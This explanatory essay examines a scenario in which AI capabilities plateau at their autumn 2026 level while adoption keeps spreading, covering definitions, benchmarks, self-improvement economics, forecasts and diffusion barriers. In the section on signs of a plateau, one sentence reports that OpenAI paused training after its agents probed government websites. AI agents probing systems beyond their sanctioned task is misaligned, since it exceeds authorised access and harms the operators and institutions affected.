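# Powerful but Non-Transformative AI Spread Through the Economy: What It Speeds Up and What It Leaves Alone

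## What a plateau of powerful AI means

A plateau of powerful AI is a possible future in which the best AI systems stop gaining new abilities before they transform civilisation, while people, firms and public bodies keep finding uses for existing systems. This had not happened by autumn 2026, when AI was still advancing fast. The possibility matters most to those who fund work that takes decades, such as the search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease or the campaign to end factory farming. They have to plan both for AI that transforms civilisation soon and for AI that stays roughly as good as it is while its use spreads.

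Suppose it is 2040, and the strongest general model can do about what the strongest could do in autumn 2026. It can often finish, without help, a programming job that would take a skilled engineer a working day or longer. It can read a thousand papers overnight, or discuss a rash or a lease competently. It still makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. Most of the change since 2026 has been in how models are deployed and used. The same work costs a small fraction of what it did, and much of it runs on a phone. A rural clinic gets a second opinion on every X-ray. A four-person firm runs its accounts, contracts and customer service through software agents. Courts, tax offices and schools have rewritten their procedures around the tools, some of them badly. Drug trials still take years, and most people still work in jobs that someone from 2026 would recognise.

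In the reference case, capabilities stay near those of the strongest systems of autumn 2026 for at least fifteen years. A pause of two or three years would end before most long-horizon work had produced results, so planning for one would be of little use to a funder. The systems are powerful. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for the British civil service, describes current AI as highly autonomous and ahead of experts in certain domains. The systems are also diffused, meaning that ordinary organisations use them routinely and have reorganised to do so. Finally, they are non-transformative, which is harder to define because writers on AI use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes.

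### How large a change counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it satisfies any one of three conditions:

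- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

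Readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger on those charts than anything else, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

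A single threshold that high leaves no word for technologies that change a great deal but fall short of it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels instead. All of them require "practically irreversible" change, which no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Narrowly transformative AI causes such change in a single domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI causes it in most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in productivity is a key sign of it. Radically transformative AI changes the measures of human progress themselves, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The terms are easy to confuse because Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to the paper's "radically transformative". The reference case uses the word in Karnofsky's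 sense, so AI in 2040 may well be as transformative as electricity was and still count as non-transformative.

Other tests each require one dramatic consequence: AI has doubled the rate of technological progress, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend.

A single system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A model that could do the tasks behind half of 2016's wages would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition on the day of its release. If licensing rules, liability and habit then kept most employers from using it for thirty years, and the workers it displaced found other jobs, it would fail the unemployment test and perhaps the historical comparison. Karnofsky grants that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. A research system might double the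 pace of invention and leave nearly everyone in work. A model with formidable hacking skills, confined to its developer's data centre, might be able to take over if misaligned and yet have no visible effect on the economy. These results differ partly because some tests measure what a system could do and others measure what has happened in the world, and the two diverge for decades during a plateau with wide diffusion.

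A technology can miss the top bar and still rank among the most important in history. Electricity is a good example of the middle level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Yet it falls below Karnofsky's bar on Muehlhauser's charts, and it did not leave half of humanity without work. It is hard to say whether it doubled the rate of technological progress, because it arrived around the same time as the internal combustion engine, cheap steel and the telephone. Comparing electricity with the industrial revolution is also a little unfair, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count the whole shift to continuing economic growth as part of that revolution, and they concede that no single technology has clearly produced change on that scale alone.

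The internet meets the test of breadth, but the evidence that it raised productivity is weaker than for electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that the internet now mediates most knowledge work, which would have sounded crazy at the start, and that it gutted some professions, yet had only small effects on productivity.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is narrowly transformative at most. Structural biologists are unlikely to go back to working without it, but it performs one step of research and leaves the others to people, so it fails every broader test. It is important because it makes research itself more efficient. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of tool an "invention of a method of invention"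 and counts the compound microscope as one.

### What stops and what carries on

In a plateau, frontier capability stops improving. Frontier capability is the hardest work that the best available system can do, under good conditions and at any price. The price of that work can keep falling, companies can keep building products around the AI, and users can keep getting better at choosing tasks for it and checking the results.

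In the "Plateau" scenario of *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), developers run short of high-quality training data and then of investors, and frontier progress stalls during 2026. Developers turn to distillation, which compresses a large model into a smaller, cheaper one with little loss of performance. Capable models then run on phones without an internet connection, and small groups adapt them to their own languages and trades. Events have already overtaken the scenario's dates, but distillation would work as well if progress stalled at a higher level of capability.

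Gains in capability are sometimes hard to separate from gains in use. The Government Office for Science expects that even in a marked slowdown, developers could gain some capability by finding new ways to integrate AI systems and turn them into products. A workable rule is to count a gain as better use, which a plateau allows, if any earlier system could have done the task with good tools and an expert user. If no earlier system could have done it under any conditions, the frontier of capability has moved.

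Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor borrow three stages from the study of how innovations spread: invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. Creating a new large language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Narayanan divides diffusion again, into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own measure: benchmarks for the models, "uplift" studies for whether a product helps its users, surveys for adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. In a plateau, benchmark scores stop rising, but the other three measures can keep rising.

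They could rise for a long time, because a capability can be available to the public long before most people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI made the switch between models automatic, a product change that required no new discovery about how to train a model.

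A freeze also affects whether AI remains a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that most industries use and that prompt further inventions in them. Baily and colleagues list three criteria: wide adoption, abundant knock-on innovation, and continual improvement in the core technology. They contrast the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but the extra growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo let factory owners remove the belts and shafts that had tied every machine to a central engine, and then redesign the factory, so one gain led to another. A plateau removes much of the continual improvement, though falling prices preserve part of it, and leaves adoption and knock-on innovation unaffected. Whether frozen AI would behave more like the bulb or the dynamo therefore depends mostly on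 how many ways of reorganizing work around it remain undiscovered.

### How a plateau differs from a winter and from slow diffusion

AI has been through two "winters", periods when interest receded after a boom. According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, one followed the excitement of the 1950s and the other the second wave of the 1980s. Funding and use both collapse in a full winter, whereas in a plateau use holds up or grows, even if funding for ever larger models disappears. CFG's scenario describes such a plateau in an ending called "A bright winter". A giant training run in 2027 brings only modest gains, AI shares plunge and start-ups fold, but coding assistants, research tools and digital companions keep tens of millions of users each. By 2029 AI is an ordinary tool, and a hospital administrator would hardly have noticed what investors experienced as a winter.

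The same scenario has a second ending, in which the training run succeeds and the stall ends within months. This ending warns that a plateau can seem permanent to people living through it even when it is temporary.

People often confuse slow diffusion with a plateau because both predict gradual change. But Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known proponents of slow diffusion, expect the effects of AI to take decades even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their thesis surged after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, since AI as Normal Technology does not claim that progress will stall. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader takes Narayanan to expect AI to improve continuously over a few decades until it is very like artificial general intelligence, able to stand in for people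 in much of what they do, and objects to calling that "normal". If that reading is right, slow diffusion eventually transforms the world, unlike the reference case, though an observer might struggle to tell the two apart in the first ten years.

Official forecasters also separate the speed of AI progress from the speed of adoption. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four scenarios, including "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". The Government Office for Science describes two scenarios with the same slow technological progress but different levels of adoption. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and it has little effect on the economy. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, the economic uplift is modest and many workers lose their jobs. The reference case is nearer to "Open Frontier", except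 that progress stops instead of slowing and the scenario extends well past 2030.

### Why the level of the freeze matters

"AI stops improving" describes very different worlds depending on when it stops. Two variants of the reference case mark out the range.

In the low variant, capabilities fall back to the level of mid-2025 and stay there, perhaps because later systems prove too costly or unreliable to run widely. CFG describes the models of that time as strong in coding and mathematics, where answers are plainly right or wrong, but still prone to invent facts. It describes general agents, which are programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf, as slow, expensive and easily sidetracked. At that level AI is an assistant, and a person has to divide the job into tasks, assign them and check the results.

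The reference case is little more than a year of progress further ahead, but the difference is large. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software task frontier models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. The measurements cover only software, and the office warns against assuming the same autonomy in other work. Even so, a person can now hand over a whole job instead of part of one.

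In the split variant, general agents stall at the autumn 2026 level while specialised scientific tools, including AlphaFold's successors, keep improving. CFG's scenario suggests why this could happen, because its developers make striking gains wherever software can grade a model's answers automatically, but the skill doesn't carry over to other domains, and each new domain needs its own grader. Fields with good data and checkable answers could therefore keep advancing after general progress ends.

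A university laboratory looking for a new antibiotic would get different help from AI in each of the three cases. In the low variant, AI reads papers quickly for the scientists and helps them with code. In the reference case, an agent runs the whole data analysis overnight and drafts the trial protocol, and the scientists spend the morning finding its errors. In the split variant, they have all of this, and the program that predicts which molecules will kill the bacterium without harming the patient also improves every year, so the laboratory gets better drug candidates. The laboratory still has to grow cultures and recruit patients in all three cases.

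The split variant is also the closest to the edge of the definition. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for AI that speeds up a few highly important areas of science while remaining limited in others. If the specialised tools improved far enough, the world could still pass his threshold for transformative AI without any further improvement in general models.

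## Whether AI could stall at this level

The argument that AI will stay near its autumn 2026 level has three premises: the methods behind today's systems are running into limits, AI does not yet speed up AI research enough to keep progress going once money, chips and staff stop growing, and no new method will arrive in time. The third premise is demanding because the reference case lasts at least fifteen years. Progress could also stop for outside reasons, such as a shortage of data, chips or electric power, a loss of investors' confidence, a war, or a pause that governments impose or developers agree on.

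### The trend up to autumn 2026

The broadest measure of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was still rising in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining results from many tests into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for Astra (September 2026). Epoch puts the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was slightly faster.

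Scores on some of the hardest individual tests rose much more steeply. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

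*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The time horizon rose steeply up to that point, but METR's figures cannot show whether the rise continued.

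A program can check the answers to most of these tests, and progress is patchier elsewhere. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), for example, reports that a top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time.

### Limits of the current methods

The most recent authoritative statement that scaling is reaching its limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel's main conclusions include that scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computing power, produced the chief advances of the past five years but now faces constraints on both. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year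 AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing power for frontier models costs too much.

Constantin reports, though, that the panel expects a change of method, with further gains coming from better algorithms, more compact models and letting models reason for longer. The panel also concludes that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, quotes the AI Index, another Stanford publication from the same year, as concluding that "AI capability is not plateauing."

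Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. In an article in the French magazine Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, the reference case could still fail, because language models might improve far beyond the 2026 level without ever matching people in every area.

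Claims that scaling has hit a wall have a poor record. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes how the first wall appeared. GPT-3 and GPT-4 made their leaps through pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Both were larger than their predecessors and trained on more text. Some time after GPT-4, developers found that making models larger and training them more brought diminishing returns. In the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task.

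OpenAI released the first reasoning models in late 2024. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an ordinary model of similar size would have needed ten times as much training compute to match them on certain science and mathematics tests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* reports that OpenAI's models scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 64.2% for people. François Chollet, an AI sceptic who designed the test to be hard for AI, said the results meant he had to change his view of what AI could do.

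Two weeks after GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025, Newport asked whether existing AI was about as good as it would be for a while. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and he expected post-training to yield better products but no more large leaps. Within about seven months, METR had tested a model with at least four times GPT-5's time horizon, and within about a year, models had almost solved FrontierMath's hardest tier.

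Part of Newport's account has held up. The AI100 panel agrees that the frontier has moved from scale towards reasoning. Newport also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who was not hearing many companies say that the 2025 models were much more useful to them than those of 2024, and higher test scores do not show that he was wrong. Newport's mistake was to assume that progress would be small once it no longer came from pretraining. The evidence supports the claim that one method of improvement can reach diminishing returns, but the reference case needs all the available methods to do so at about the same time, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

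### Whether AI research can feed itself

If chips and staff stopped growing, progress could continue at speed only if AI did enough of the research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much is enough. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Three quantities matter:

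- *a* is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms get 1% better.
- *b* is the percentage change in that pace when AI models become 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage change in the models' capability when algorithms get 1% better.

With computing power and staff held fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. If the sum is less than 1, algorithms keep improving, but their growth rate falls. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find, so whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much the models add.

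On a rough calibration, AI's feedback into its own development could sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the Epoch index made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported speed-ups to estimate the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is too weak for now, but has been strengthening and could cross the threshold in the near future.

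Six weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a less settled answer by separating two kinds of progress. AI can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it has already learned. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks that still needed people would limit the pace of research. If it only learned more tasks, a fixed stock of chips would be spread ever more thinly across them. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles both AI labour output and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research.

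Tadepalli's best estimates just meet the condition. A return above 1 is enough, and the estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could stop the process.

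An acceleration might also be short or narrow. Suppose half the cost of training a model goes on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Making the first process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by 50%, which is the most AI can save. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms and other easily checked work while the abilities that matter to most of the economy lag behind. The technology writer Ramez Naam may have found a hint of this in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while the Epoch index rose on trend. This is one commentator's interpretation of one company's tests, so it is weak evidence on its own.

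Even if the feedback stays weak, AI does not have to stall. The threshold applies when computing power and staff are fixed, but both have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at the leading laboratories doubles or triples. The chip stock cannot keep growing that fast for long, because fifteen years at that rate would multiply it about 60 million times. Once the growth slows, weak feedback means that AI progress slows too, which makes a long slowdown plausible. But in the basic model progress never stops, so systems in 2041 would still be better than those of 2026 unless capability hit some hard ceiling.

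### The chance of a new method

It is fairly plausible that no important new method will arrive in the next three years, but much less plausible over the next fifteen. The fifteen years before autumn 2026 included the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition, the transformer design behind today's language models, large-scale pretraining and reasoning models. Reasoning models arrived less than two years after GPT-4, at about the time that gains from pretraining were slowing. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* classes the move to reasoning as a new paradigm and raises the possibility that "iterated distillation" could bring further gains. Developers using this process let a model think for a long time, train it to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat.

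Past progress doesn't guarantee more, because each idea can be found only once. Tadepalli observes that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size better against the amount of training data. If a slowdown drove investors away, as happened in the AI winters, fewer people would be looking for new ideas. A reader commenting on Newport's essay objected that human brains run on "algorithms and science, not magic", so machines far more able than today's must be possible. That is a good reason to doubt a permanent ceiling, but not to expect such machines by any particular date. The reference case could still hold if the necessary discovery came in 2045.

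### Signs that would reveal a plateau

Benchmark scores can level off because a test has run out of difficult questions. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath, which leaves its successors almost no room to do better, and METR's tasks stop being informative at 16 hours. Neither test could show much progress in 2027, however much there was. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes technical progress as faster than many of the frameworks meant to evaluate it.

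Faulty tests can make AI progress look faster or slower than it is. The Decoder reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. But OpenAI's audit in February 2026, which Epoch describes on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which can make a stalled model appear to improve. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions, which can make an improving model appear stalled.

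New tests on which models still score far below the maximum are a better guide. ARC-AGI-3 was one in March 2026, and scores on it rose sharply within months. In a plateau, several generations of models would keep scoring low on tests like that. The comparison has to hold the surrounding software constant, because improvements to that software could keep producing gains for years after the models themselves had stopped improving. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard set-up, and 99.9% on the same day with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

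A gap between releases can also occur because a company chooses to hold back. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Public scores can then stop rising even if the company has a better model internally. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems would see the better model.

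The most telling sign of a stall would be that the best internal models hardly improve even as computing power for training keeps growing, which would probably mean the methods have reached a limit. If progress slows because computing power has stopped growing, it may resume as soon as computing power grows again. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish the figures needed to judge this, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the division of research spending between staff, data and computing. The estimates they list run from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold efficiency gain each year, too wide a range for detecting a slowdown early. Even with good data, it would probably take two or three rounds of larger training runs without clear gains before a plateau became a better explanation than a lull, and nobody could tell at that point whether the plateau would last fifteen years.

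### What forecasts of arrival dates imply

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are the nearest thing to a published estimate of the chance of a plateau. They differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. The philosopher Toby Ord has given a probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published one for AI that matches top experts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pools its users' predictions.

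| Forecast | What has to arrive | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
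| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", one system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system", which must also pass harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |

The institute's panel gives the latest dates, but it uses one of the most demanding definitions. A system could transform the economy and still be worse than a good professional in a few occupations. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

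These dates set an upper limit on the probability of the reference case. A plateau that began in autumn 2026 and lasted fifteen years would run until late 2041, so transformative AI could not arrive before then through better systems. Ord's median of 2038 leaves a little less than half of the probability for the years after 2041, so that is the limit on his figures. Kokotajlo's figures give a limit somewhere between 10% and 50%. The institute's experts put the chance of their version of AI arriving before 2100 at 80%, and half of that probability falls after 2050. Adding the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century gives a limit of at least 60%, though this figure is rough because it combines two separate medians.

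None of the forecasts sets a lower limit above zero on the probability of the reference case, because transformative AI could arrive late without a plateau. AI could improve a little every year and cross the threshold in 2050, or it could stand still until 2042 and cross in 2045 thanks to a new method. A forecaster might give both paths the same arrival date, but only the second contains the reference case. Slow, steady progress must account for some of the probability of late arrival, and probably most of it, so the probability of the reference case should be well below the limits above. It would be more direct to ask forecasters whether the best model of 2041 will score within ten points of Astra on the Epoch index.

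## How AI keeps spreading after its capabilities stop rising

If AI capabilities had stopped rising in autumn 2026, most of the work of putting AI to use would have remained. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly in the United States but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The cost of running AI can fall within months, but when people benefit depends largely on firms, which need years to reorganise, and on regulators and insurers, which need years to settle their rules.

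### Cheaper models and open models

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, divide a firm's cost of adopting AI into the fixed cost of fitting a model into the firm's own systems and the cost of inference, the computing the model uses each time it does a job. The cost of inference has been falling fast. Chips now deliver computing much more cheaply, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If all of the gain from algorithms reached running costs, a task that used a dollar's worth of computing would use about four cents' worth three years later.

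The prices customers pay are harder to track. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Soto and colleagues warn that token prices can mislead, because a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens to finish the job. Meanwhile, the boom in data centres has made memory chips more expensive, and a shortage of fast memory now limits how cheaply large models can run.

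The cost of running AI models might fall more slowly if investors stopped paying for new frontier models. The same research programmes make models both more capable and cheaper to run, so a smaller research budget would yield fewer savings. But laboratories that could no longer attract customers with better models would have to compete on price, and weaker demand for new data centres would ease the memory shortage. Costs would most likely keep falling, but more slowly. Even if efficiency improved by only 30% a year, far below the recent pace, the same work would be about fifty times cheaper by 2041.

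Much of the price competition would come from open models, which anyone can download and run. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, according to SiliconANGLE's September 2026 article *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Artificial Analysis gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. That gap is hard to convert into months, but Narayanan and Kapoor judged in May 2026 that adversaries, especially states, could match frontier capabilities within months, which suggests a short lag for well-funded developers. Because frontier capabilities stop rising in a plateau, even a two-year lag would disappear early in the fifteen-year period.

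Few people had switched to open models by 2026. Carollo and colleagues cite a March poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers using AI chose an open model, and business data with a similarly low share. But use of open models was growing quickly on low-cost platforms that serve heavy users, which may be an early sign of wider adoption.

Cheaper computing does little to reduce the fixed cost of adopting AI. Suppose a hospital group must spend $2 million to fit an AI system to its records and $200,000 a year to run it. A 90% cut in running costs would save $180,000 a year, but the group would still need the $2 million and the staff to do the work.

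### Why consequential uses change slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 applications in which institutions use predictions of people's behavior to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

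One reason for the caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. Epic, which sells records software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the usual treatment for sepsis. That was a strong clue in past records, but it does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the problem.

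Developers can fix such faults by learning from real use, but they can't gather that experience quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of road trials. Organisations also hold a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

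Regulation also delays the spread of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

AI also brings little benefit when it speeds up a step that was not delaying the work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that earlier software has already delivered much of the possible gain in many workflows, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise.

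Products can get around some of these limits by using AI where its mistakes do little harm. A doctor can use an unreliable model to check a diagnosis, because a mistaken objection wastes a minute and a correct one may save a patient. Even this use has spread slowly. In surveys by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors reported using a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

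### The speed of consumer adoption

The main reply to this argument is that people have adopted AI very quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, compared with only 20% for personal computers after three years.

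Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such comparisons ignore cost and intensity of use. Computers were expensive, while anyone could try ChatGPT for free. In August 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. ChatGPT's growth in its first two months mostly reflected curiosity, and it apparently took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million.

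Generative AI's share of American work hours has since risen from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this proves AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The fast growth in work hours, though from a low base, gives that point some support.

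Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests two ways adoption could speed up. AI might adapt to workplaces, whereas earlier technologies forced workplaces to adapt to them. Or firms that adopt AI quickly might drive out cautious ones, much as Uber expanded in disregard of taxi laws. The first possibility depends largely on AI continuing to improve, so a plateau would make it less likely. The second would remain possible, because a start-up built around 2026 models could still take customers from an established competitor in 2035. Such competition would have less effect in drug approval or public administration, where a newcomer can't simply replace the institution in charge.

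### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David showed how long reorganisation can take. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the start of the move to electric power to the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam in manufacturing only in about 1920, and the transition was not complete until the 1940s.

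At first, many factory owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, which saved little. They redesigned their factories around the production line much later. Workers then had more autonomy, so owners had to change how they hired and trained people. Firms in different industries had to work all of this out by experiment.

The comparison with a plateau is imperfect because electrical equipment kept improving throughout those decades, so some of the later gains came from better machines. Reorganising an office may also be quicker than rebuilding a factory. But computers followed a similar course. According to Mint, productivity growth disappointed for years after personal computers became widespread, and much of the American revival in the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to transform logistics and stock control.

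In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how this kind of reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. Consider a firm whose 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year:

1. The firm buys an AI system. Ten employees spend a year cleaning up records, rewriting procedures and training their colleagues.
2. The other 90 employees produce 90 units. Statisticians see 100 workers and 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%.
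3. The ten employees have in fact produced a valuable asset, a better-organised firm, but the accounts do not record it. If the asset is worth the 10 units that the firm gave up, true productivity has not changed.
4. All 100 employees then return to ordinary work and produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the unrecorded asset.
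5. Eventually the firm spends only enough to maintain the asset. The two errors then roughly cancel out, and measured growth is about right again.

On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

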